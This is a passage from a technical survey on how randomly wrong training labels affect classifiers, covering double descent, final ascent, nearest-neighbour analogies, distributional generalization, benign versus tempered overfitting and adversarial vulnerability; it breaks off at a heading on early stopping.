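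The effect should also be fairly mild near the noise threshold if a least-squares fit classifies the clean data well. Near the threshold, the ideal scores are all close to zero, where cross-entropy is almost quadratic. Its minimum is therefore roughly a scaled-down version of the least-squares fit to the clean labels, with the same decision boundaries. A linear classifier fitted by least squares should get most MNIST digits right, so this effect probably doesn't explain why the accuracy of Rolnick and colleagues' perceptron fell to about 40% at α = 100.

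### Why a richer class of models escapes

In the worked example, the linear classifier fails because two weights can't give three different points the score 2.2. If the model could assign any score to any point, it would give all three 2.2 and classify them correctly. Long and Servedio explain the difference in terms of the loss from each error. A linear model has to make either many errors with small losses or a few with large losses, while an unrestricted model can keep the loss from every error equally small by predicting with the same limited confidence everywhere.

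van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, extend this beyond cross-entropy. With two classes and a noise rate below one half, an unrestricted model is as accurate with noisy labels as with clean ones for every loss whose unrestricted minimum is the best possible classifier. For linear models the result fails for every loss of the kind that Long and Servedio studied, though symmetric losses avoid the problem even there.

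Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that the linear model caused the failure shown in 2010, which many researchers had blamed on convex losses or boosting itself. They ran one boosting algorithm on the same points with four different losses and three kinds of model. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers made the Bayes-optimal predictions every time. Linear classifiers fell to 50% accuracy with all four losses when γ was small.

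The test with trees is easier than it sounds. A decision tree splits the inputs into groups, called leaves, and makes one prediction for each. All the true labels in this dataset are +1, so a tree with a single leaf can match them all by predicting +1 for every input, as the linear classifier can once a constant is added.

Mansour and colleagues also give a more general argument for trees, applying the majority argument to each leaf separately. With a loss that treats the two classes alike, noise below the threshold leaves every leaf's prediction unchanged. Each leaf has its own score, so higher confidence in one part of the input space doesn't force higher confidence in another, unlike in the linear model.

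This analysis assumes that the learner sees the whole distribution, so each leaf contains labels in exactly their expected proportions. The nearest-neighbour result relies on the same assumption. Each point appears many times, and the classifier combines the noisy labels from all its copies. Fixed-size MNIST contains each image only once, so the classifier has no copies to combine.

van Rooyen and colleagues note that a richer class of models generally needs more data. In a finite dataset, the freedom to choose a score for each point separately also makes it possible to memorise wrong labels. A model can fail because it has too little of this freedom to express the right probabilities, or because it has enough to fit each noisy label and not enough data to average out the errors.

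## Whether larger models do better or worse under label noise

A network that is just large enough to memorise its wrong labels can do worse than both a smaller network and a much larger one. At a fixed noise level, test error usually falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the network gets wider. The peak occurs near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can first fit every training label, including the wrong ones.

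In some experiments, error keeps falling beyond the peak as the network widens. In others it rises again, so a medium-sized network is best.

### The error peak at the interpolation threshold

Researchers call this fall, rise and second fall in test error as models grow double descent. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, showed it in 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 0% to 20% of the labels wrong, in steps of five points. The four stages of each network had k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, and the researchers changed the network's size only by varying k, up to the standard value of 64. They trained every network for 4,000 epochs with Adam, using random crops and flips of the images but no weight decay.

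With clean labels, test error levelled off around the threshold. Adding noise turned this plateau into a peak, and more noise made the peak higher and moved it to wider networks.

The threshold depends on the training procedure as well as the network. Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error. They propose that increasing this complexity lowers test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may raise test error when the two are about equal. They don't specify how close "about equal" is. The hypothesis predicts that anything that makes the training set harder to fit will move the peak in test error to larger models, and this happened with label noise, random crops and flips, and extra examples. For some widths near the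 peak, even four times as much data did not reduce test error.

Linear regression shows why the peak occurs at the threshold. Suppose a model with m independent Gaussian features fits n examples whose labels contain noise of variance σ². When m is below n − 1, the noise adds σ²m/(n − m − 1) to the expected squared error. When m is above n + 1, and training picks the smallest weights that fit the data, the noise adds σ²n/(m − n − 1). With 1,000 examples, the added error is about σ² for 500 features, 110σ² for 990, 111σ² for 1,010, σ² for 2,000 and 0.11σ² for 10,000. At the threshold, only one set of weights fits all the labels, and those weights may be very large. With more features, many sets fit, and training can find a small one. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that deep networks behave similarly.

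In linear regression, noise raises the peak without moving it, because the threshold is always at m = n. In a classifier, noise also moves the threshold, because there is more to memorise when fewer labels follow a pattern. Gu (2024), in *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent*, measured this on 4,000 MNIST images, using networks with one hidden layer of 1 to 1,000 units. The threshold was at about 15 units with clean labels, 20 at p = 0.2 and 40 at p = 0.6. The information needed to memorise the labels also roughly doubles between the two noisy settings, from about 5,000 to 10,800 bits. Memorising noise can't explain the whole threshold, because the network needed about 15 units even with no added noise.

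In Gu's results, large networks also lost their advantage as noise increased. With clean labels, test error fell steadily as the network widened. At p = 0.2, test error peaked at an intermediate width, but the widest networks still had much lower error than the small ones. At p = 0.6, a network with 1,000 units had about the same test loss as one with five.

Part of the peak comes from differences between networks trained on the same data. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, for which the lowest possible expected loss is 2.303. At k = 14, near the peak, ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they made confident predictions that were usually wrong. They also trained networks with random noise added to each weight update and a penalty on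 large weights. Averaging the predicted probabilities of eight such runs gave a loss of 2.303.

That comparison changed the training method as well as averaging the predictions. Cheng and Spiegel tested averaging alone by combining ordinary networks. At p = 0.2, averaging 32 or more networks removed the rise in test error between k = 8 and k = 10. With completely random labels, the loss still rose between k = 10 and k = 14 after they averaged 16 networks.

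Stopping training at the best epoch usually removes the peak, because the network has not yet fitted the wrong labels. The only exception Nakkiran and colleagues found was a residual network on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping may be one reason double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size.

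Very long training can also reduce the damage from label noise. In wide residual networks on noisy CIFAR-10, test error fell, rose and fell again as training continued, and in some cases with 10% noise it ended below its first minimum. Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST network was still far below its best accuracy after 200 epochs, but they trained it for much less time and without crops or flips.

### Final ascent in very wide networks

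Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that with enough noise, test loss can rise again in the widest networks, an effect they call final ascent. They observed it in two-layer networks on MNIST, and in 34-layer residual networks and vision transformers on CIFAR images. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, the residual networks showed ordinary double descent with a weight decay of 0.0005 and final ascent with 0.001.

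To measure how much predictions varied, Xue and colleagues trained each of these networks on a separate part of the data. They split MNIST into 20 parts of 3,000 digits each, and CIFAR-10 into five parts of 10,000 photographs each.

More training data reduced the effect. At 60% noise and a weight decay of 0.001, final ascent appeared when the networks trained on a twentieth of MNIST or CIFAR-10, but not on half of MNIST or a fifth of CIFAR-10. On all of CIFAR-10 with a weight decay of 0.0005, 40% uniform noise did not produce final ascent, but 40% noise that favoured particular wrong classes did.

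The amount of noise and data can't be the only cause of final ascent. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and a weight decay of 0.001, it appeared at 20% noise in an experiment that used squared error and 1,000 epochs, but was absent at 60% noise in another that used cross-entropy and 500 epochs.

Xue and colleagues explain final ascent by splitting the expected test error into three parts:

- Squared bias is the error of the average prediction over many retrained networks. It falls as width grows.
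- Clean variance is how much the predictions would differ between retrained networks if all labels were correct. It rises and then falls.
- Noise variance is the extra variation caused by wrong labels. It grows with width, in proportion to the amount of noise per training example.

With enough noise, the growth in the third part outweighs the decline in the other two. Xue and colleagues derived this for a linear network that predicts a number. Its first layer has fixed random weights, and its second is fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They assume far more examples than input dimensions.

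In that limit, the network learns each direction in the input space with some strength s, and the expected error in that direction is

(λ₀/(s + λ₀))² + κ(s/(s + λ₀))².

Here λ₀ is the penalty, scaled to the amount of data, and κ is the label-noise variance divided by the number of examples per input dimension. The first term is the error from shrinking the true signal, and the second is the error from fitting noise. A wider network has larger values of s, which reduces the first term and increases the second.

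With λ₀ = 1 and κ = 0.5, the error averaged over all directions is 0.55 when the width equals the number of input dimensions, 0.36 at three times that width, 0.42 at ten times and 0.49 at 100 times. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

In this model, error rises again because the penalty stays fixed while the network grows. A penalty that suits a narrow network has little effect on a very wide one. Raising λ₀ to 50 at the greatest width reduces the error to 0.33, lower than any width achieves with λ₀ = 1. This also explains why Xue and colleagues found final ascent more pronounced under stronger regularisation, which helps medium-sized networks while the widest ones still fit the noise.

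The theory doesn't explain all of the experimental results. With enough noise, final ascent also appeared on MNIST without weight decay. The theorem also doesn't describe interpolation, because a linear network trained on far more examples than input dimensions can't fit every noisy label, however wide it is. Simulations with less data come closer to interpolation, and they showed final ascent even with half as many examples as input dimensions.

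Final ascent can also occur with methods designed for noisy labels. Xue and colleagues saw it on the full CIFAR-10 dataset with 40% uniform noise when they used early-learning regularisation, which keeps a network's predictions close to its own earlier ones. Outside classification, *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) reports the same pattern in networks that learn to reconstruct their inputs, when the training data are extremely noisy.

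### Modular arithmetic with wrong answers

*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) found that larger networks did better even after fitting all the noise. The networks learned to add two numbers modulo 113, the same prime that Song and Ye used for division. This gives 12,769 pairs of numbers and 113 possible answers. The networks trained on half the pairs, some of which had wrong answers drawn uniformly from the other 112.

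The networks had one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 units, or about 6,000 to 1.4 million parameters. They trained for 200,000 epochs, using the whole training set in every update. Test error showed double descent. Among the networks that fitted every training label, wider ones were generally at least as accurate as narrower ones. The pattern was similar with three optimisers, with 40%, 50% or 60% of the pairs used for training, and with subtraction and multiplication.

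The benefit of extra width depended on the activation function. With ReLU, accuracy kept improving as width increased over the tested range. With GeLU (a smoother alternative to ReLU) or an activation that squares its input, accuracy reached a ceiling. Liu and Lu suggest that the symmetry of these functions restricts how a network can store noise without disturbing the rule.

Stronger weight decay moved the interpolation threshold to wider networks. Networks below the threshold often gave the correct sum even for pairs with wrong training labels. So among networks that fit the noise, the largest may be best, but preventing a network from fitting the noise may also work well.

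The networks seem to learn the addition rule and the wrong answers together. In a known exact solution for the squaring activation, each hidden unit responds to the two inputs a and b with waves of one frequency ω:

cos(2πωa/113 + φ_a) + cos(2πωb/113 + φ_b).

Squaring this sum produces a wave that depends on a + b. The unit's output weight for each possible answer c is another wave of the same frequency, with phase φ_a + φ_b. Multiplying the two gives a term proportional to cos(2πω(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is the correct answer. The terms from units with different frequencies all peak at that answer, and their contributions to the other answers largely cancel.

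Liu and Lu found a similar structure in ReLU networks trained on noisy labels. For each hidden unit, they kept only the strongest frequency in its weights. The resulting network was almost perfectly accurate on test pairs, even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. Before this filtering, the memorised answers had obscured the rule. In a transformer, a similar filter raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 100% to 36.8%.

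The filter relies on knowing that the solution consists of waves. Selecting useful hidden units without this knowledge improved accuracy much less, so the rule and the memorised answers seem to be spread over many of the same units.

Larger networks did not reliably do better when their design prevented them from fitting the noise. Liu and Lu tested a network that treats a + b and b + a identically, so it can't fit both labels when random noise makes them differ. Its accuracy varied irregularly with width. When they made the noise symmetric, so that both sums had the same wrong label, the network could fit every label and accuracy again improved with width.

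Liu and Lu also report that networks fit wrong labels before correct ones at the start of training, the opposite of the order seen on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their gradient measurements may support this for modular arithmetic, but their MNIST results don't. After one epoch with 5% noise, a network matched 2.9% of correct labels and 10.9% of wrong ones, but ordinary mistakes alone would have matched about 10.8% of the wrong ones. By the second epoch, it matched 46.3% of correct labels and 6.5% of wrong ones, again close to the 6.0% expected from ordinary mistakes.

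### What noise does to the hidden layers

The arithmetic networks kept a useful rule internally while giving wrong outputs. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in image networks. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images and five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, at several widths and noise levels.

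They used a measure called information imbalance to compare layers. For each image, they found its nearest neighbour according to one layer, then checked how close that neighbour was according to another layer. A score near 0 means the first layer predicts the second layer's neighbours well, and a score near 1 means the two are unrelated.

When two networks of the same width started from different random weights, the imbalance between their last hidden layers followed a double descent curve, much like test error. In the widest networks it fell almost to zero at every noise level. Wide networks trained on clean labels and those trained on moderately noisy labels also had nearly equivalent hidden layers. Test error was still higher with noise, and the difference appeared in the final step, where the network turns its hidden layer into ten class scores.

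This doesn't necessarily mean that wide networks learned good features despite the noise, because two wide layers can agree without having learned much. A very wide layer with random weights already preserves much of the information in an image, and Umar and colleagues found that wide layers trained on clean labels became nearly equivalent to such random layers.

Completely random labels damaged the hidden layers. Umar and colleagues trained new classifiers on the correct labels and found that those using hidden layers from networks trained on random labels were less accurate than those using layers with untrained random weights. The gap narrowed as networks had more parameters per training example. In small networks, however, moderate noise made the hidden layers slightly more informative and reduced test error on MNIST.

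### Why the experiments disagree

The runs in which final ascent appeared at 20% noise differ from the modular arithmetic runs in many ways.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Xue and colleagues | Xue and colleagues | Liu and Lu |
| Number of classes | 10 | 10 | 113 |
| Training examples | 3,000 | 10,000 | about 6,400 |
| Network | Two-layer ReLU | 34-layer residual | Two-layer, mainly ReLU |
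| Training loss | Squared error | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Epochs | 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Examples per update | 64 | 128 | All |

The two studies also compare different groups of networks. Liu and Lu's conclusion is about networks that have already fitted every label. Final ascent includes cases where a medium-sized network does better than a wide one, possibly because the medium-sized one hasn't fitted the noise. Both results could therefore be true of the same task.

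In some cases, final ascent may be the usual rise towards the interpolation threshold. Xue and colleagues count a simple U-shaped curve as final ascent. Weight decay moves the threshold to wider networks, so a curve still rising at the widest network tested might fall again at greater widths. Checking this would require the training accuracy at each width. This explanation doesn't work for curves that had already risen and fallen before the final rise.

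**Noise per example.** Xue and colleagues provide good evidence that noise per example matters, because they varied the amount of data while keeping the network, noise level and weight decay fixed. But noise per example does not clearly explain the difference from modular arithmetic. Each label carries about 0.45 nats of information about the correct answer with 113 classes and 80% wrong labels, and about 0.43 nats with ten classes and p = 0.6. The arithmetic networks had about twice as many examples as the MNIST networks, but fewer than the CIFAR-10 networks.

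Both studies varied weight decay separately, and their results are compatible. Stronger weight decay delays fitting the noise, which can favour medium-sized networks. But Liu and Lu also increased width with weight decay fixed, and accuracy did not fall in the networks that had fitted the noise, so the linear model's fixed-penalty explanation is incomplete.

**Training time.** Larger arithmetic networks memorised their labels faster, so a wider image network may fit more of the noise in the same number of epochs, which could contribute to final ascent. Final ascent also occurs in ridge regression, which has an exact solution and no stopping time, so faster memorisation isn't necessary for it. The arithmetic networks also trained for much longer, which may have given them time to learn the rule after memorising the labels.

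Task structure is a plausible explanation, but neither study tests it by comparing widths on both kinds of task under the same training conditions. Modular addition has one exact rule that covers every input, and a few waves can represent it. Image classes have no such rule, so a network has to rely on similarities between images, and a memorised wrong label can affect its predictions for similar new images.

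**Width and architecture.** The main experiments changed only width within one type of network, so they are better evidence about size than Rolnick and colleagues' comparison of different architectures, in which the larger ones did better. Gu's results show that a type of network with more parameters can be less accurate. At the same k, the residual networks had more parameters than the convolutional ones, and at first they did better at intermediate widths, but with added noise the widest convolutional networks were five percentage points more accurate.

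Even within one architecture, the number of parameters doesn't determine the effect of noise. Xue and colleagues removed randomly chosen weights before training and kept them at zero. On noisy CIFAR-10, wide networks with very few of their weights left had the lowest test loss. In the linear model, removing weights is equivalent to strengthening the penalty, but in a residual network with 50% noise, removing weights gave a lower test loss than any weight decay they tried.

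## How wrong labels reshape decision boundaries

To match a wrong label, a network has to put that training image inside a decision region of the wrong class. If these regions are tiny, the network can memorise every wrong label and still classify almost all new inputs correctly, but if they are large, it also gets many nearby inputs wrong. Final accuracies close to 1 − ρ suggest that real networks often make these regions large.

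### Two squares with a fifth of the labels flipped

Suppose the inputs are points in a plane. Class A fills a square with sides of length 1, class B fills an identical square to its right, and a gap of width 1 separates them. The training set has 100 points scattered at random in each square, and 20 points in each square have the other class's label, so the noise level ρ is 0.2.

A straight line down the middle of the gap classifies every new point correctly. It matches only the 160 correct training labels, because no straight line can separate a single flipped point in the middle of a square from the points around it. Training a linear classifier with cross-entropy on unlimited data would find this line, since the flips affect both squares equally. With 200 points the line will tilt a little, but the gap is wide enough that it will still separate the squares.

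The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives each training point a cell containing all the inputs closer to it than to any other training point. An average cell covers 1% of a square, so the cells of the 20 flipped points in each square cover about 20% of it. The rule assigns the wrong class to inputs in these cells. A cell typically borders about six others, so the chance that a flipped cell borders only correctly labelled cells is about 0.8⁶, or one in four. The other flipped cells merge into larger regions of the wrong class.

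A vote among the M nearest training points removes most of the islands. With M = 15, the vote is wrong only where at least eight of the 15 nearest labels are flipped, which happens at about 0.4% of inputs.

A network that has fitted all 200 labels must have an island around every flipped point, but the labels don't determine how big the islands are. Discs of radius 0.01 would cover about 0.6% of the squares, and discs of radius 0.03 would cover about 5%.

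| Classifier | Training labels matched | Accuracy on new points | Where it predicts the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 80% | about 100% | almost nowhere |
| Nearest neighbour | 100% | 80% | in the cell of every flipped point |
| Vote of 5 neighbours | 81% | 94.2% | where at least 3 of the 5 labels are flipped |
| Vote of 15 neighbours | 80% | 99.6% | where at least 8 of the 15 labels are flipped |
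| Fitted network, islands of radius 0.03 | 100% | about 95% | in a disc around every flipped point |
| Fitted network, islands of radius 0.01 | 100% | about 99.4% | in a smaller disc around every flipped point |

### Why copying one neighbour gives an accuracy of 1 − ρ

The nearest-neighbour result extends to K classes and to classes that aren't perfectly separated. Let a be the probability that the nearest training example has the same true class as the new input. The rule's accuracy then follows the formula for accuracy on noisy labels, except that the noise is now in the prediction instead of the test label:

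accuracy = a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ/(K − 1).

When a is close to 1, the accuracy is close to 1 − ρ. Below the noise threshold it can never be higher.

Voting raises the limit, as long as the neighbours share a class. In the two-square example, accuracy rises from 80% with one neighbour to 89.6% with three and 94.2% with five. Heavier noise requires more neighbours to reach the same accuracy, and a dataset may not contain enough similar images of the same class.

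The formula helps to interpret the final accuracies of Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST network, which exceeded 1 − ρ by 5.5, 5.9, 3.0 and 0 points at ρ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A vote among a few neighbours can produce accuracy above 1 − ρ, which copying a single neighbour's label can't. With ten classes and ties broken at random, a vote among three neighbours from the test image's true class would exceed 1 − ρ by 12.4, 13.3, 8.0 and 1.8 points. The network's excess varies with ρ in much the same way but is less than half as large.

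The network may have mostly copied the closest memorised label and averaged only a little over similar images. The few wrong labels it hadn't memorised could account for less than one point of the excess at the two lower noise levels. Other mixtures of copying and voting could give similar numbers, so the match doesn't prove that the network works like a nearest-neighbour rule.

### Test errors that mirror the training labels

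Noise that affects some classes more than others gives better evidence, because it shows whether the test errors have the same pattern as the training errors. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) sorted CIFAR-10 into animals and objects, then labeled 30% of the cats "object". They trained a wide residual network until it matched every label. On the test set, the network classified about 30% of cats as objects, with largely no effect on other animals, although the training labels did not identify which animals were cats.

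They also relabelled a share p of one CIFAR-10 class as another and varied p from 0 to 1. The share of test images that the network put in the wrong class rose roughly in line with p, whereas the best possible classifier would ignore the noise until p reached 0.5 and then switch completely. In a further test, they kept half of each class's labels and moved 20% to one wrong class and 30% to another. The network made each kind of error at close to its training rate, although the best classifier would have ignored the noise because the correct label was still the most common in every class.

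Nakkiran and Bansal call this distributional generalization: a classifier's outputs on the test set have nearly the same distribution as its outputs on the training set. Their main conjecture is about any way of sorting inputs into groups that the same kind of model could learn, with error at most τ, from the same number of examples. Within such a grouping, the joint distribution of group and predicted label on test data should differ from that of group and training label by at most τ. (The difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap in the probability that the two distributions give to any event.)

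The network must be able to learn the grouping, which explains why the cat experiment failed with a multilayer perceptron. That network couldn't reliably distinguish cats from dogs even when trained on correct labels, so it couldn't confine its errors to cats. Under uniform noise, the natural grouping is the true class. If the conjecture holds, a network that has fitted every label will be right on about 1 − ρ of the test images in each class and will spread its errors evenly over the other classes.

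The conjecture has been proved for the nearest-neighbour rule, assuming that the nearest training example to a random test input is itself distributed almost like a random input. Under this assumption, the neighbour's group and label have nearly the right joint distribution. Because the rule can learn the grouping, the neighbour is in the same group as the test input with probability at least 1 − τ, so replacing the neighbour's group with the test input's group changes this joint distribution little.

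Ensembles reproduce less of the label noise than single networks do. If each network's prediction for an input is roughly a random draw from the noisy-label probabilities, the most common prediction among many networks approaches the most probable label, which is the correct one when the noise is below the threshold. Nakkiran and Bansal found that ensembles of networks, random forests and votes among several neighbours behaved much more like the best possible classifier than their individual members did.

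The pattern also holds before a network has fitted its labels. During training on noisy CIFAR-10, the network's confusion between classes grew at nearly the same rate on training and test images. The conjectures are still incomplete because they don't specify which models and datasets they cover. Some of the kernel experiments also did not match the predictions.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

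A small training set can't show whether the damage from memorised labels would disappear with more data. Mallinar and colleagues classify learning methods by the limit of their expected test error as the number of examples goes to infinity. For K equally common classes, there are three cases:

- Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the Bayes-optimal error.
- It is tempered if the error settles above that level but below 1 − 1/K, the error of random guessing.
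- It is catastrophic if the error approaches 1 − 1/K.

The nearest-neighbour rule is tempered, since its error settles near ρ when the classes are well separated. A vote among a fixed number of neighbours is tempered too. With five neighbours and 20% of labels flipped, the error stays at 5.8% however much data there is. The error disappears only if the number of neighbours grows with the dataset, for example in proportion to log n. Such a vote no longer matches every training label, so Mallinar and colleagues call it benign fitting.

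Their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks showed tempered overfitting when trained until they fitted every label. The researchers also measured the size of the effect on a dataset of house-number photographs, restricted to the digits 0 and 1. As the training set grew, the test error of fitted residual networks settled on a roughly straight line against the share of flipped labels. Each extra percentage point of flipped labels added about one point of test error, which matches the nearest-neighbour formula.

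An even simpler task, in which the inputs were points on a sphere and all had the same true class, gave a similar result. A three-layer perceptron that fitted a few flipped labels made errors on new points, even with a large training set. So tempered overfitting doesn't require a complicated boundary between the true classes.

Theory gives a more precise result for kernel regression, which predicts a number from an input's similarity to each training example. The eigenvalues of the similarity function measure how easily the method fits smooth and jagged patterns. If the i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−b), with b > 1, and the method fits the training data exactly, the expected squared error on new noisy data approaches bσ², where σ² is the noise variance. An error of σ² is unavoidable, and memorising the noise adds the remaining (b − 1)σ².

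For the Laplace kernel, which measures similarity by an exponential function of distance, b is (d + 1)/d for d-dimensional data. The added error is therefore σ²/d, which is half the noise variance in two dimensions and a tenth of it in ten. The eigenvalues of a kernel that describes certain very wide ReLU networks decay at the same rate. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues decay much faster, and its error grows without limit. Adding any fixed positive penalty on the fitted function makes all of these methods benign.

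These formulas use approximations from statistical physics and apply to squared error, where high dimensions reduce the damage. They don't explain the slope of about one for classification, which Mallinar and colleagues left as an open problem. Their experiments don't contradict proofs of benign overfitting, many of which assume that the number of dimensions grows with the number of examples. The experiments keep the task fixed and add data, which is closer to ordinary practice, but they can only estimate the limit from datasets of moderate size.

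### Decision regions in real networks

Decision regions in image space are hard to see because the space has thousands of dimensions. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues instead took the plane through three images and recorded the network's prediction at 2,500 points on it. Their fragmentation score is the number of connected decision regions in the plane, averaged over 1,000 sets of three images.

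The experiments used the same residual networks and long training as the double descent experiments on CIFAR-10, with either clean labels or 20% uniform label noise. With noise, fragmentation peaked sharply near the interpolation threshold, at a width of about k = 10, as did test error. At that width, the planes contained many small, irregular regions, even around correctly labelled images, and the locations of the regions varied most between networks trained from different random starting weights. Much narrower and much wider networks had fewer regions, and their boundaries varied less from run to run.

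At k = 10, the mislabelled images in the example planes lay just inside the boundaries of regions of their assigned class, but at k = 64 they lay near the middle of smooth regions. To check this on more images, Somepalli and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest change of prediction along random directions. Beyond the threshold, this distance increased with width, including for mislabelled images, so the islands around them grew while test error fell. They concluded that the error peak comes mainly from unnecessary fragments, and much less from the islands that memorisation requires.

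*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022) found the same growth with a different method. The researchers made a series of increasingly altered copies of each training image by removing some of its fine detail, then measured how the network's loss on the assigned label changed along the series. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, without weight decay or random image alterations.

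In networks near the threshold, the loss rose steeply as soon as the image changed, especially for mislabelled images. In the widest networks, the loss stayed low and almost flat, so these networks confidently predicted the wrong label throughout a volume around each mislabelled image. This contradicts a common idea from polynomial regression, that a large model fits each noisy point with a narrow spike and otherwise follows the true function.

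Test error can fall even as the islands grow if the regions around correctly labelled images grow too. To test this explanation, Gamba and colleagues corrupted 80% of the labels in 20 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and left the other classes clean. As networks widened, test error showed the usual second fall in the clean classes but not in the corrupted ones. Smoothness seems to help around correct labels and do harm around wrong ones, so average test error falls when most labels are correct.

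Both studies measured islands by making small changes to individual training images or by taking steps in random directions. Few test images lie where these methods reach, so an island can probably grow considerably by these measures without covering many test images.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, confirmed the peak in convolutional networks with 10% of the labels corrupted, and also found it in the hidden layers, where it weakened with depth. They tested whether fragmentation could predict the gap between training and test accuracy in a public benchmark of networks with varied designs and settings. The benchmark scores how much a measure reveals about this gap after accounting for the training settings. On the held-out tasks, the number of regions scored 17.0 on average. The share of the plane assigned to classes other than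 the three images' own scored 25.9, close to the 27.3 of the best existing measure. This fits the two-square example, in which accuracy depends on the total area of the islands, not their number.

Wrong labels also affect a network's internal representation, but the effect takes time to appear. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) compares equal-sized groups of clean and mislabelled CIFAR-10 images within the same residual network. It measures persistence, which is roughly how long loops among the points representing the images last as the distance for joining two points increases. The groups didn't differ detectably at epoch 10, but by epoch 50 the mislabelled images had higher persistence in all eight runs at each of two noise settings.

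### Why small islands leave many inputs open to attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier misclassify it. Vulnerability to these perturbations depends on how many inputs lie near an island, whereas test accuracy depends on how many lie inside one.

In the two-square example, suppose a network's islands are so small that they hardly affect its accuracy. About 44% of new points still lie within 0.1 of a flipped training point, so moving them that far is enough to change the prediction. With 400 training points per square and the same noise rate, about 90% do. More data can therefore make the network more vulnerable even if the islands shrink and its accuracy improves.

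Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this idea into a theorem for two classes. In a simplified form, suppose that N balls of radius r together contain a share c of all inputs. Each ball contains inputs from one class only and holds at least c/N of the total. If the training set has at least

(N/(ρc)) ln(N/δ)

examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, an attacker who can move inputs by 2r can fool any classifier that fits every label on at least a share c of inputs.

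The proof is short:

1. A random training example lands in a given ball and has a wrong label with probability at least ρc/N.
2. The chance that none of n examples does so is at most exp(−nρc/N). Multiplying by N bounds the chance that any ball lacks a mislabelled example, and the sample size above makes this at most δ.
3. Every input in a ball is then within 2r of a mislabelled example, where the classifier predicts the wrong class.

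With enough training examples, even rare errors put a wrong label near every input. If 100 balls cover all the inputs, about 3,800 examples are enough for this with 95% confidence at ρ = 0.2, and about 76,000 are enough at ρ = 0.01.

Sanyal and colleagues tested the effect on an artificial dataset made from one image of a 0 and one of a 1, with random pixel noise added to each copy. When the pixel noise was weak, the copies were too similar for the network to memorise flipped labels, and it resisted attacks. With strong pixel noise, the network fitted every label, and its error under attack rose considerably over a range of label-noise rates while its ordinary test error stayed near zero. The successful attacks mostly moved an image's internal representation close to those of mislabelled training images of the other class. Far fewer attacks succeeded early in training, before the network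 had fitted the flipped labels. On the full MNIST dataset, error under attack also rose much faster with label noise than ordinary test error did.

The theorem needs tight clusters that each contain a single class, and real images may not form them. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed this assumption and proved that, with enough data, if a classifier fits the noise, an attacker can fool it on at least a quarter of inputs. They estimate that this guarantee requires more than 10^784 examples for MNIST-sized images, although the effect is already visible with 50,000. They also proved that no general theorem can do much better, because for some data a classifier can fit exponentially many noisy labels and still resist small perturbations.

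So the vulnerability of real networks to small input changes must depend both on their fitting wrong labels and on the shape of the regions they learn around mislabelled points. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data that lie on a line in a plane. The wrong region around each mislabelled point is shaped like a T. Its thin stem crosses the line, so almost no real inputs fall inside it, but its wide head sits just above the line. A small upward push therefore moves many correctly classified inputs into the wrong region. If image networks behave similarly, they can classify natural images accurately but misclassify slightly altered versions of them.

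Uniform noise may exaggerate how much wrong labels increase vulnerability to adversarial attacks. Paleka and Sanyal trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as resistant to attack as those trained on the original labels, while networks trained with uniform noise at the same rate were clearly more vulnerable. A likely reason is that people tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few others near them.

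Networks trained on standard datasets also have decision boundaries close to their test images, so wrong labels aren't the only cause of adversarial vulnerability. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the distance to the boundary for 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, without adding label noise. For each image, they found the shortest change that altered the prediction, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close between these directions too. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images, moved the boundaries further away and made them flatter. The training method affected both distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

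## Training choices when labels are randomly wrong

When a large network loses accuracy to uniform noise, most of the loss usually comes after its best epoch, so the most important choice is when to stop training. In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs, small changes to the training settings did little to prevent this loss. Averaged over four noise levels, final accuracy was 40.3 points below its peak with the standard settings, 39.5 with light weight decay, and 38.3 with a gradually falling learning rate.

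### Choosing when to stop

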